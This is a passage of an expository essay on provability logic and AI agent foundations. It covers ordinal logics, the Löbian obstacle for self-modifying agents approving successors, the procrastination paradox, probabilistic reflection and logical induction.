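But each theory is incomplete, because a program can still check its axioms. T₁ does not prove Con(T₁), T₂ does not prove Con(T₂), and the same holds at every later stage. Let T_ω be the theory that combines the axioms of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. A program can list these axioms too, so T_ω does not prove Con(T_ω). A machine that automatically adds a consistency axiom at every step in effect produces the theorems of T_ω, so it never proves Con(T_ω).

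Adding the reflection principle for PA gains more than adding Con(PA). The principle implies Con(PA), as the case of 0 = 1 shows. It also includes the statement "if PA proves ¬Con(PA), then ¬Con(PA)". Since Con(PA) holds, PA does not prove ¬Con(PA), so T₁ is consistent. Repeating the argument gives the consistency of T₂, T₃ and every later finite stage. Adding reflection once therefore proves everything that any finite number of these consistency axioms can. The enlarged theory is still incomplete, because Gödel's first theorem applies to it too.

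### Turing's ordinal logics

We can continue past T_ω by adding Con(T_ω), which gives T_ω+1. Adding Con(T_ω+1) then gives T_ω+2, and so on. The labels on these stages are ordinals, which extend the whole numbers. The first ordinal after all the whole numbers is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω + ω, ω² and larger ordinals.

Turing studied such sequences in his doctoral dissertation, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1938), which he published in 1939. He used the term "ordinal logic" for a rule that assigns a formal system to each description of an ordinal. At each stage he added reflection statements rather than consistency statements alone. He accepted that no complete system could be wholly mechanical, but hoped to confine the non-mechanical steps to recognising that certain formulas describe ordinals. He also hoped to measure the depth of a theorem by the smallest ordinal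 needed to prove it.

Turing's completeness theorem seems at first to fulfil much of this hope. For every true statement of the form "program P never halts", there is a description of ω + 1 for which the resulting theory proves the statement. Goldbach's conjecture and Fermat's last theorem, which was unproved at the time, both have this form, so if either is true, some theory only one step beyond T_ω proves it.

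The theorem relies on a trick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* shows that the trick works even at the first step:

1. Let P be the program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture.
2. Define a theory S that has all the axioms of PA, and also has the axiom 0 = 1 if P ever halts. A program can list these axioms by running P alongside.
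3. If the conjecture is true, P never halts, and S has exactly the same axioms as PA.
4. If P halts, S is inconsistent. PA can prove this conditional, so PA + Con(S) proves that P never halts, which is Goldbach's conjecture.

If the conjecture is true, Con(S) and Con(PA) both express the consistency of a theory with exactly PA's axioms. But a person who is sure that PA is consistent can't infer Con(S) without first knowing that the conjecture is true, so they can't use the proof to find out whether it is.

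Turing's version puts the trick into the description of ω. A program lists the stages T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on while P runs. If P halts, the program lists a stage that comes after the entire sequence. In that case the combined theory would contain an axiom stating its own consistency, making it inconsistent by the second theorem. The next stage includes the axiom that the combined theory is consistent, so it proves that P never halts. This proof doesn't use the earlier consistency axioms.

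Turing recognised the problem and wrote that his completeness theorem was "of no value" because anyone who used it would be assuming the truth of the result. He also found that completeness ruins the plan to measure depth, which works only if a stage's theorems depend on the ordinal and not on how one describes it. He proved that, with almost any reasonable way of describing ordinals, no complete ordinal logic has this property.

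### Feferman's completeness theorem

Turing expected that his sequences would also prove every true statement of the form "for every x there is a y such that …", where a program can check the last part for any given x and y. Feferman showed that they don't, because however far one iterates the reflection principle □φ → φ, the resulting theory proves only what follows from PA plus all the true statements of the form "P never halts".

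To see why, take the reflection statement □φ → φ for some stage, and suppose that everything this stage proves follows from PA plus those truths. There are two cases:

- If the stage does not prove φ, then ¬□φ is a true statement that a certain search never halts, and □φ → φ follows from it.
- If the stage does prove φ, then φ already follows from PA plus those truths, and so does □φ → φ.

Either way, everything the next stage adds follows from the same truths. Goodstein's theorem does not follow from PA even with all these truths as axioms, so no stage can prove it.

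Feferman (1962), in *Transfinite recursive progressions of axiomatic theories*, instead used a stronger principle called uniform reflection. For a formula φ(x), it states that, for every number n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n) is true. Adding this principle to PA once is enough to prove Goodstein's theorem. For each starting number, PA proves that the Goodstein sequence reaches 0, and PA also proves that such a proof exists for every starting number. By uniform reflection, it follows that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0.

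Feferman showed that iterating uniform reflection yields proofs of every true sentence of arithmetic. For each sentence, some description of an ordinal below ω^(ω^(ω+1)) gives a theory that proves it. This doesn't contradict Gödel's theorem, because the description varies with the sentence, and no single theory in the collection proves them all.

Pakhomov and colleagues give a new proof that makes the role of the description clearer. A well-order is an ordering with no infinite descending sequence, and ordinals measure the lengths of well-orders. For any arithmetical sentence φ, one can write a program that orders numbers in a way that is a well-order if and only if φ is true. Iterating uniform reflection along this order, with one extra stage, gives a theory that proves induction along the order and therefore proves φ. But one has to know that φ is true to know that the order is a well-order,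 and so that the theory is trustworthy.

They also found how many stages are needed. For any true statement of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z …", some ordering of length ω + 1 is enough. Adding another "there is" and another "for every" raises the length to ω² + 1, and so on. These are small ordinals by logicians' standards. Pakhomov and colleagues regard these bounds as a negative result because they make the smallest ordinal needed a poor measure of a sentence's strength. If one uses only natural descriptions of ordinals, the number of stages does reflect a theory's strength.

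The gain therefore depends on choosing the right path through the ordinals. A path consists of compatible descriptions of longer and longer sequences of stages. Feferman and Clifford Spector proved that uniform reflection can go through all the ordinals that programs can describe and still miss a true statement of the form "P never halts", as Franzén points out in the mailing-list post *Consistency of formal systems*. Other paths yield every arithmetical truth, but *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) notes that identifying such a path is harder than identifying the truths themselves.

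A reasoner could still make progress by iterating reflection along ordinals it has good reason to recognise. Another post in the same discussion, *Progressions of theories*, explains that a theory reached this way expresses part of our implicit mathematical knowledge if we know that its label describes an ordinal. No program can recognise all and only the labels that describe ordinals, so recognising them never becomes routine.

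### A consistent theory with a false axiom

A reasoner might try to avoid such judgements by adopting any axiom that doesn't contradict its current theory. Suppose it starts with PA and adds ¬Con(PA), the statement that PA is inconsistent, to form a theory U.

U is consistent if PA is. If U proved a contradiction, PA could prove that U's additional axiom is false, and so would prove Con(PA). The second theorem rules this out. But U is unsound, because its additional axiom is false. It proves that a program searching for a proof of 0 = 1 in PA eventually halts, although the program runs forever.

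U proves the false statement that PA is inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so U also proves that PA proves the Riemann hypothesis and that PA proves its negation. Since U contains PA's axioms, it also proves that U is inconsistent. A reasoner that relied on U would therefore conclude that it can prove 0 = 1, though it would never find a proof. If it also had a rule for inferring φ whenever it proved □φ, it would infer 0 = 1 and become inconsistent. That rule is harmless for a sound theory, which proves □φ only when it proves φ.

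Searching for contradictions would not reveal the error in U, because U is consistent. The false axiom puts no limit on the size of the number that supposedly codes a proof of 0 = 1, so a reasoner could check larger numbers forever and always conclude that it had not gone far enough.

PA is compatible with both Con(PA) and ¬Con(PA), so nothing PA proves can settle which one to add. The good reasons to choose Con(PA) come from outside PA. The axioms of PA seem plainly true of the whole numbers, Gentzen's proof derives their consistency from a principle that many mathematicians find convincing, and decades of work have produced no contradiction. A program can use these reasons too. If it treats them as evidence and not as a proof in PA, Löb's theorem doesn't stop it from adopting Con(PA).

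People who extend mathematics have to make the same kind of judgement, and they sometimes get it wrong. In the late 1960s William Reinhardt proposed an axiom asserting that an extraordinarily large infinity exists, and in 1971 Kenneth Kunen proved that the axiom contradicts ZFC. Set theorists still use many weaker axioms about large infinities. They justify them by their consequences, their connections with one another and the absence of known contradictions, but they can't prove in ZFC that the axioms are consistent with it, unless ZFC is itself inconsistent.

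## The Löbian obstacle to approving a successor

A reasoner that hands its work to another reasoner has to rely on proofs it hasn't seen. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described an agent that can't justify relying on such proofs, even when the other reasoner uses the same axioms and rules. They called this failure the Löbian obstacle. An agent design "tiles" if agents of that design approve successors of the same design, generation after generation, as identical tiles can cover a floor of any size.

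### A parent and its successor

Suppose that an agent A₁ has a goal G and reasons in a formal system T. For any action b, let Good(b) be the statement that b serves the goal. A₁ takes an action only after proving in T that the action is good. One available action is to build a successor, A₀, that follows the same rule. A₁ can read A₀'s code, so it can prove for every b that

A₀ takes b → □Good(b).

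To approve A₀, it needs to prove that

A₀ takes b → Good(b).

The missing step is the reflection statement □Good(b) → Good(b). By Löb's theorem, T proves this for a particular b only if T proves Good(b). If T proved it for all b at once, T would prove that every action is good, and checking whether A₀ proves anything would be unnecessary.

A₁ could instead work out exactly what A₀ will do and check each action. But the usual reason to build a more capable successor is that it will find actions its parent would not have found. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require that a parent be able to approve a successor without foreseeing its particular actions. They call this the Vingean principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

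Suppose A₁ controls a valve with a million settings, and its goal is to keep a water tank from overflowing. T includes equations for water flow, so A₁ can use it to calculate whether any given setting is safe. A₁ considers handing the valve to its successor A₀, which searches for proofs faster.

1. A₁ proves from A₀'s code that if A₀ chooses setting b, then T proves Good(b).
2. Setting 7 is safe, and A₁ has proved Good(7). It can therefore prove that no harm will follow if A₀ chooses 7.
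3. Setting 900 would flood the room, so T proves ¬Good(900), and A₁ can prove that T proves it. If A₀ chose 900, T would also prove Good(900). So A₁ can prove that if A₀ ever chooses 900, T is inconsistent.
4. A₁ can't prove Con(T), so this reasoning doesn't allow it to rule out setting 900.

An engineer who believes that T is consistent can finish the argument and conclude that A₀ will never choose 900. A₁ could determine which setting A₀ picks by running A₀'s entire search, but that would make A₀ redundant.

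If T is sound, every action A₀ takes serves the goal, so the obstacle gives no reason to expect that successors will go wrong. It doesn't prevent self-modification either, because a program that doesn't require a proof can still rewrite itself. A₁ can also approve some successors, such as one whose every possible action it can prove to be good. But it can't approve a successor merely because that successor acts only on proofs in T.

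### Keeping the original checker

The obstacle is easier to avoid if the successor only proves things and never acts. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, considers a machine M that builds an assistant to search for proofs in M's own system. The assistant reports that it has proved φ, a statement that would permit M to act. From the report alone, M can infer that φ is provable (□φ), but not φ itself. But M can ask for the proof and check it line by line, and M will then have proved φ too.

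A successor that submits all its proofs to the original checker therefore raises no Löbian difficulty. Weaver suggests restricting which parts of its source code a self-modifying program may rewrite. The drawback is that the checker must go through every proof in full, although everybody knows what the result will be, and some proofs are too long to write down. The program also keeps its original axioms forever. If the successor has to act somewhere the checker can't reach, the parent must again approve an agent that acts on its own.

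M could save time by acting on a proof of □φ whenever it would act on a proof of φ. This is harmless if T is sound, but it doesn't cover every case. M might prove "φ or □φ" without being able to prove either φ or □φ. It might also prove that T proves φ(n) for every number n, without being able to prove that φ(n) holds for every n. Artemov's series of consistency statements is an example.

Two broader rules fail badly. The first is to delete every □ from a theorem before deciding what it permits. PA proves "if PA proves Con(PA), then PA proves 0 = 1". Without the references to provability, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false. The second is to use a self-referential criterion P, where P(b) means "b is good, or T proves P(b)". T proves □P(b) → P(b) directly from this definition, so by Löb's theorem it proves P(b) for every action b, including harmful ones.

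### Successors with weaker systems

A parent can approve a successor whose system is weaker than its own. Let R₀ be PA, let R₁ be R₀ plus the reflection principle for R₀, and so on. An agent that uses R₅ can prove that whatever R₄ proves is true, so it can approve a successor that uses R₄. That successor can approve one that uses R₃. The fifth successor uses PA, and the process stops there.

Starting at a higher stage doesn't solve the problem. Let R_ω combine all the finite stages. An agent that uses R_ω can approve a successor that uses any finite stage, such as R₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, but only finitely many generations can follow. The same is true for larger ordinals, because every strictly descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

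Each generation can also prove less than its parent. For example, R₅ proves that R₄ is consistent, but R₄ does not. If the stages use uniform reflection, the agent that uses R₁ can prove Goodstein's theorem, but its successor can't.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) states that an agent can prove its successor's theory consistent only if the successor's theorems are a proper subset of its own. This is slightly too strong. PA + Con(PA) proves that PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent, although each theory has theorems the other lacks. The successor's theory must lack at least one of its parent's theorems, the statement that the successor's theory is consistent. That condition allows endless chains of theories.

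### Chains without an end

Suppose that every theory in an infinite sequence T₀, T₁, T₂ … contains PA, and that each includes the reflection principle for the next. Writing □ₙ₊₁ for provability in Tₙ₊₁, the extra axioms of Tₙ are

□ₙ₊₁φ → φ, for every φ.

No theory in the sequence contains the claim that its own theorems are true, but an agent using one theory can approve a successor that uses the next. Such definitions pick out a unique sequence, although they look circular because each theory refers to the next and there is no last theory to start from. Stiennon (2013) writes up a proof of this, mainly by Will Sawin, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*.

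Unfortunately, all these theories are inconsistent. Let X be the statement "every Tₙ is inconsistent".

1. Suppose that PA proves X. Every Tₙ contains PA, so every Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent, meaning that Tₙ₊₁ proves 0 = 1.
2. One of the axioms of Tₙ is "if Tₙ₊₁ proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". So Tₙ proves 0 = 1.
3. Therefore, if PA proves X, X is true. PA can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem PA proves X. Since PA is sound, X is true.

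Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repaired the sequence by adding a condition to the axioms. The axioms of Tₙ now read "if n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF, then □ₙ₊₁φ → φ". Assuming that ZF is consistent, PA can verify the condition for any particular n by calculation, so each Tₙ still proves the reflection principle for the next theory. But PA can't prove that the condition holds for every n, because that statement is Con(ZF). Step 2 therefore no longer works for all n at once, and they proved that the new theories are consistent. Every generation's theory is also at least as strong as PA.

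However, these theories prove falsehoods. Let X now be "every Tₙ proves that ZF is inconsistent", and suppose that PA proves X. Each Tₙ can then prove that ZF is inconsistent by considering two cases. If n codes a contradiction in ZF, then ZF is inconsistent. If it doesn't, then Tₙ₊₁'s theorem that ZF is inconsistent is true. X therefore follows from the supposition that PA proves it, and Löb's theorem again implies that X is true. An agent that relied on these theories would conclude that a search for a contradiction in ZF will eventually succeed.

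### The procrastination paradox

No clever choice of axioms could have avoided such falsehoods. Suppose that a series of agents shares the goal of pressing a button at least once, with no deadline. Agent n is in charge on day n and reasons in Tₙ. It leaves the button alone if it can prove that a later agent will press it, and otherwise presses it. It can reason like this:

1. Tomorrow's agent will either press the button or not.
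2. If it does, a later agent has pressed the button.
3. If it doesn't, that is because Tₙ₊₁ proves that some agent after tomorrow's will press it. By the reflection principle for Tₙ₊₁, this is true.
4. Either way a later agent will press the button, so there is no need to press it today.

Every agent finds this proof, so nobody ever presses the button. Each theory proves that somebody will press it eventually. But for any particular day, each theory can also check the proof found by that day's agent and so prove that the agent does not press the button. PA + ¬Con(PA) has the same defect.

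The argument needs only a small part of the reflection principle. "Somebody will press the button" means that on some day the agent in charge finds no proof, however long it searches. This has the form "there is an x such that for every y …", and a theory is 2-consistent if all its theorems of this form are true. The paradox therefore proves that no program can list an infinite sequence of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories in which each proves that the next is 2-consistent. Łełyk and Walsh (2025) start from this theorem in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* and investigate sequences that no program can list, but agents that are programs would presumably build successors according to a rule.

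An endless chain of sound theories therefore has to rely on a weaker guarantee. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, presents such a chain, found in work with Paul Christiano. Each theory proves only that the next is consistent.

This is enough for some goals, because a consistent theory's theorems of the form "P never halts" are true. A parent that knows its successor's theory is consistent can therefore rely on a proof that the tank will never overflow, as long as any overflow would happen at a definite time and could be confirmed by a calculation in the theory. The parent can't rely on a proof that somebody will eventually press the button.

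### A countdown of unknown length

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other construction uses the same theory in every generation. They call it parametric polymorphism, a term from programming for code that works with many types of data. The theory has an additional symbol, κ, which stands for some whole number that the axioms don't specify. Its extra axioms, one for each formula φ, are

κ > 0 → (□φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1)),

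where □ means provability in this same theory. So when the theory proves something about κ, an agent may conclude that it is true of κ − 1, provided that κ isn't already 0.

If the rest of the theory is sound, these axioms are true for any value of κ. They are trivially true for κ = 0, because the condition κ > 0 fails. Suppose they are true for κ = n. Then everything the theory proves is true for κ = n, which is what the axioms require for κ = n + 1.

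In the earlier water tank example, the goal is now to prevent an overflow for the next κ days. A₁ is in charge today and A₀ takes over tomorrow.

1. A₀ acts only after proving that the tank won't overflow for κ days from tomorrow.
2. If κ > 0, A₁ can infer that the tank won't overflow for κ − 1 days from tomorrow.
3. A₁ checks for itself that the tank won't overflow today. Together with step 2, this covers κ days from today.
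4. If κ = 0, there are no days to cover.

A₁ can therefore approve A₀, and A₀ can approve its own successor in the same way. Since κ can be any number, people who believe the underlying theory is sound can conclude that the tank will be safe for as long as the chain lasts. The agents can't draw this conclusion, because the theory doesn't prove that κ is greater than 0. It's also unclear what a real agent would believe about κ, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff didn't offer the construction as a realistic design.

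*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a forum post, uses a similar countdown without a new symbol. Programs answer two questions, whether they want chocolate and whether they accept a given program as their successor. A program wins if it says yes to chocolate, every successor it accepts says yes, every successor those accept says yes, and so on. Otherwise it loses. Each program can find out whether PA proves any given statement. Suppose that a program X always says yes to chocolate. There are several possible rules for accepting a successor Y:

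- X accepts Y if PA proves that Y wins. This rule is safe, but X rejects itself. If PA proved that X wins, it would prove that no program that refuses chocolate provably wins. PA would then prove its own consistency.
- X accepts Y if PA proves "if X wins, then Y wins". X now accepts itself, but it also accepts every loser. If X accepts Y and X wins, then Y wins by definition. So if PA proves "if X wins, then Y wins", that statement is true. PA can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it proves "if X wins, then Y wins" for every Y.
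- X accepts Y if PA proves that, for every n, if X can't lose within n steps, then Y can't either. Losing in one step means refusing chocolate, losing in two means accepting a program that refuses it, and so on.

The third rule works. X can't lose in one step. If PA is sound, the successors X accepts can't either, so X can't lose in two steps. Its successors then can't lose in two steps, and so on. X accepts itself, because "if X can't lose within n steps, then X can't lose within n steps" is a truth of logic. It also accepts every program that PA proves to be a winner.

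X succeeds because it only has to prove that a successor is at least as good as X itself, not that the successor is good. The confidence that X is good comes from people who believe PA is sound. This division of labour is sensible, but a successor may inherit any flaw in X.

### Assertibility in place of proof

Weaver changes the criterion for when an agent may act. He adds a predicate for "it is assertible that φ", written As(φ). It means that φ has a perfect rational justification, which need not be a proof in any particular formal system. An agent may always infer As(φ) from φ, but it has no general principle for inferring φ from As(φ). The logic is intuitionistic, so an agent can't assume that each statement is either assertible or not.

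These restrictions prevent the usual paradox. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L holds, then L is assertible, which contradicts L. So L is false. A contradiction would follow if we could use classical logic to conclude that L is assertible and then infer L from As(L), but Weaver's system allows neither step.

The system also has an axiom stating that all its main axioms are assertible. With this axiom, it can prove that all its theorems are assertible, and that its own consistency is too. Gödel's second theorem doesn't forbid this, because the system still doesn't prove that it is consistent. Weaver then adds a rule that if φ permits an action, As(φ) permits it too. When the assistant reports a proof of φ, M can infer As(φ) and act without reading the proof. The rule also handles the cases that accepting □φ didn't cover.

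Weaver proves that if the underlying theory is sound, the system never proves a false arithmetical statement assertible. Consistency is not enough, because starting from the consistent theory PA + ¬Con(PA), the system proves As(0 = 1), and since everything follows from 0 = 1, every statement becomes assertible. An agent with this one false axiom would be permitted to do anything, so its designers need good reasons from outside the system to believe that the theory is sound.

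Approving a successor that acts on its own is harder, because the parent has to vouch for all the successor's decisions in advance. In Weaver's solution, each agent Mᵢ acts only after proving that the action will make G assertible κᵢ times over, as in As(As(… As(G) …)), where κᵢ = κᵢ₊₁ + 1. If M₂ acts, the system proves that the action makes G assertible κ₂ times over. Whatever the system proves is assertible, so M₁ can prove that building M₂ makes G assertible κ₂ + 1 = κ₁ times over, which meets M₁'s own standard.

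No ordinary whole numbers satisfy all these equations, because a whole number can't decrease by 1 forever. The equations are still consistent, since any proof uses only finitely many of them. Weaver calls his system "admittedly nonstandard" and doubts that the problem has a standard solution as posed.

### Whether the obstacle matters

All these constructions concern agents that act on formal proofs, and today's AI systems mostly don't. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) argues that the obstacle also affects the standard logics of knowledge and belief that economists and computer scientists use to model rational agents. The most popular logic of knowledge includes the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, and it implies that agents know what they know. If such an agent can also reason about sentences like "if I know this sentence, then φ", Löb's theorem applies,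 and the agent knows every φ. The usual logic of belief has a similar problem, because it includes the axiom that agents never believe contradictions.

Ahrenbach proposes two weaker logics that avoid this result. But defenders of the standard logics can reply that they never allowed such sentences. Ahrenbach answers that human-like agents can understand them, and that models of common knowledge already contain a self-referential sentence, roughly "φ is true and everybody knows this". That sentence is much tamer than the one in Löb's proof because it doesn't make anything depend on the agent's knowledge implying φ, so a logician can accept it without accepting the other.

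Critics have also questioned how useful proofs would be to a real agent. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out that a proof about the environment depends on assumed probabilities, such as those of what the agent will observe and whether its memory is reliable, and concludes that such proofs are no more reliable than statistical calculations. This is true of the water tank, where a proof that a setting is safe is only as reliable as the equations for the flow of water. The criticism shows that solving the Löbian problem would not give certainty about the physical world, but A₁ would be unable to approve A₀ even if the equations were perfect.

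Reasoning with probabilities might avoid the obstacle. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that it doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically, though he did not prove that any such agents tile. Demski and colleagues sketch tiling results for agents that choose the action with the highest expected value. They still aim to find conditions under which an agent's properties survive self-modification, but have moved away from agents that need proofs.

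Some critics would instead keep an outer level of the system fixed, such as a learning algorithm or a proof checker, and let everything inside it become more capable. This uses the original checker's approach on a larger scale and avoids having to solve the general problem. It works as long as the outer level is well designed and stays in place. A system free to redesign all of itself could replace that level too, and would then need some basis for judging the replacement.

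Defenders of the research worry that an AI system could become good at improving itself before anybody understands when it should trust the result. They don't expect advanced systems to get stuck at the obstacle. They treat the proof-based agent as an idealised case that makes the difficulty precise, because the agent knows its successor's code perfectly and still can't justify relying on it. But the case leaves out most of the reasons people have for relying on a new system. Löb's theorem doesn't rule out omitted reasons such as tests, experience with earlier versions, or a belief in the soundness of the system's methods that doesn't rest on a proof using those same methods.

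## Self-trust with probabilities instead of proofs

A reasoner could trust a successor because the successor's conclusions are probably right, without proving that they are. The reasoner would need to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own probabilities. Self-reference causes problems here too, and the classic example concerns truth.

### Tarski's theorem

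Tarski proved in the 1930s that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can define truth for its own language. Suppose arithmetic had a formula True(x) such that True(φ) ↔ φ held for every sentence φ. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L equivalent to ¬True(L), so True(L) would be equivalent to its own negation. A richer theory, such as set theory, can define truth for arithmetic but not for its own language.

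Replacing "true" with "has probability 1" doesn't solve the problem by itself. Suppose a theory includes the principle that whatever has probability 1 is true and the rule that every theorem has probability 1. A sentence equivalent to "this sentence does not have probability 1" then leads to a contradiction, much as in Chalmers's reply to Penrose about reasoners who are certain they are sound. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022) calls this the Kaplan–Montague paradox. Theories of truth avoid the corresponding contradiction by omitting either the principle or the rule.

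### A reflection condition with a margin of error

In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász presented a different solution in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. In *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, described it as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

They considered a reasoner that gives every sentence φ a probability P(φ), in a language with a symbol for P itself. The probabilities must be coherent, which means that they obey the laws of probability and every theorem has probability 1. They must also satisfy a reflection condition for all fractions a and b:

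if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

If P(φ) is 0.7, the reasoner is certain that its probability for φ lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and in any narrower range around 0.7, but it need not be certain that the probability is exactly 0.7. A comment on the forum post *walkthrough of definability of truth* identifies a version of the condition with ≤ in place of the first two < signs. Nothing could satisfy that version, because with a = b = 0.7, the reasoner would have to be certain that a number lies strictly between 0.7 and 0.7.

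The margin of error prevents a contradiction from the probabilistic version of the liar sentence. Let G be equivalent to "P(G) < 0.5".

- If P(G) were below 0.5, the reasoner would be certain of this, and hence of G. P(G) would then be 1.
- If P(G) were above 0.5, the reasoner would be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0.
- P(G) is therefore exactly 0.5. The reasoner is certain that P(G) lies between 0.4999 and 0.5001, but it gives only a 50% probability to P(G) being below 0.5.

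The proof that such probabilities exist provides no way to calculate them. It assigns to each coherent P the set of coherent functions that would satisfy the reflection condition if the symbol in the language referred to P. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some P belongs to its own set, but doesn't identify that P.

No program can approximate coherent probabilities for PA to within 0.1. If one could, the recursion theorem would give a program e that calculates the approximate probability of "e outputs 1", then outputs 0 if the result is at least 0.5 and 1 otherwise. PA proves what e outputs, so it either proves or refutes the sentence. The sentence's probability must then be 1 or 0, and the approximation is off by at least 0.5.

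A reasoner with these probabilities is also certain of some falsehoods. Let H be equivalent to "P(H) < 1". If P(H) were below 1, the reasoner would be certain of that and hence of H, so P(H) would be 1. P(H) is therefore 1, which makes the reasoner certain that P(H) is below 1, and so that P(H) is below 1 − 1/n for some whole number n. But it is also certain that P(H) is above 0.9, above 0.99 and so on, so it gives probability 0 to each particular n. The theories in the procrastination paradox have the same defect. The forum post *reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* states the general result that all such probabilities are concentrated on structures with extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on.

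Probabilistic self-trust also has a limit like that of the second incompleteness theorem. The reasoner can be certain that its probabilities are coherent, but it can't give any positive probability to the claim that they both are coherent and satisfy a reflection principle stated in its own language, according to *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*.

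### Logical induction

No program can compute coherent probabilities, so a real reasoner has to start with incoherent ones and improve them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that does this by simulating a stock market.

1. A separate program lists theorems. For example, on day n it might list every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters.
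2. Each day the algorithm sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70%.
3. Traders are programs that buy and sell shares at these prices. Each trader must work out its strategy for day n in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
4. We value a trader's holdings under every assignment of truth values that the theorems listed so far allow. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed loss but have no upper limit.
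5. The prices form a logical inductor if no such trader exploits them.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. If the theorem is listed on day 10, the trader has risked about $5 by then and gains 50 cents a day from then on, so it exploits the market. A trader can also profit without any information about what a sentence means. For example, if φ and "not not φ" have different prices, it can buy the cheaper one and sell the other.

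Traders' strategies must depend continuously on the prices. Without this requirement, a trader could exploit a sentence that is true if and only if its price today is below 50 cents. It would make money at any price by buying below 50 cents and selling at 50 cents or above. A continuous strategy that buys at some prices and sells at others must do neither at some price in between, and the algorithm can choose a price close to that one.

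To set the prices for day n, the algorithm combines the first n traders from a list of all efficient traders. It limits each trader's budget and gives less weight to those later in the list. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most a tiny amount. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that the search succeeds. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so these prices prevent every efficient trader from exploiting it.

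### Belief in consistency

In a logical inductor for PA, assuming PA is sound, the price of every sentence approaches a limit, and the limits are coherent probabilities. The prices can also become accurate long before proofs are available. If a program can quickly write down a series of theorems, φ₁, φ₂ and so on, the price of φₙ on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if the proofs are extremely long. If that price kept falling below 95 cents, a trader could profit by buying then and waiting for the proofs.

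This gives the inductor a form of trust in PA. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows, and let φₙ be the statement that no PA proof of at most f(n) symbols ends in a contradiction. PA can prove each of these statements, so the probability of φₙ on day n approaches 1. The same is true of the matching statements about ZFC if ZFC is consistent, although ZFC is stronger than PA. A program that presumed every theory consistent until somebody found a contradiction would do as well on these statements. But a logical inductor also learns to recognise inconsistent theories from any series that a program can quickly write down, even if the shortest contradictions are very long.

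The probability of Con(PA) itself never approaches 1. PA does not refute ¬Con(PA), so the price of ¬Con(PA) can't approach 0. If it did, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents or less, another at 25 cents or less, and so on. The trader would spend at most $1 in total, but PA would never rule out that each share is worth $1.

None of this conflicts with the second incompleteness theorem, because PA already proves each of the finite statements and the inductor remains uncertain about the general one. The theorem only rules out a proof of Con(PA), so the inductor could even give Con(PA) a high probability. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method can have coherent probabilities in the limit and also become certain of every general statement whose instances it keeps confirming. People who accept Con(PA) can instead condition the inductor's probabilities on it, which produces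 a logical inductor for PA + Con(PA).

### Trust in future beliefs

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a logical inductor comes to trust its later probabilities. Roughly, if it supposes today that its probability for φ on some later day will be above p, its probability for φ under that supposition is at least p. For example, on the supposition that it will later be over 95% confident in φ, it should now be at least about 95% confident in φ. This resembles the reflection principle, "if I prove φ, then φ", so Löb's theorem might be expected to cause a problem.

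Löb's proof doesn't work for the inductor because the inductor knows its own probabilities only approximately. Replacing "is provable" in the proof's sentence with "has a price of at least 80 cents on day n", and letting φ be 0 = 1, gives "if this sentence has a price of at least 80 cents on day n, then 0 = 1". This sentence is true exactly when its price on day n is below 80 cents. Löb's argument requires that a reasoner who believes the sentence also be certain that it believes it. But as n grows, the sentence's price on day n approaches 80 cents so closely that no efficient trader can predict which side of 80 cents it will fall on.

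The self-trust theorem needs a similar margin. Suppose φ is true if and only if its price on some later day will be below 50 cents. If that price will be exactly 50 cents, φ is false, so an inductor that supposes this should give φ a probability near 0 instead of deferring to the later price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore replace the sharp condition "above p" with a condition that takes effect gradually over a small range of prices. The inductor then gives φ a probability of about 50% when it supposes that the later price will be very close to 50 cents.

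All these results hold as the number of days grows without limit, and they guarantee nothing about any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues mention that on day 17 an inductor might give "φ and ψ" a probability of 12% and ψ alone only 1%. We could replace its prices for the first trillion days with random ones, and it would still be a logical inductor. No program can calculate, for every theorem and every margin of error, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. Such a program would let us decide which sentences PA proves.

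### Payor's lemma

Probabilities also fail to satisfy C2, one of the three conditions in Löb's proof. Write Bφ for "φ has a probability of at least 90%". If φ → ψ and φ each have a probability of 90%, ψ might have a probability of only 80%, so Bψ doesn't follow. A similar result, named after the researcher James Payor, doesn't need C2:

If T proves B(Bφ → φ) → φ, then T proves φ.

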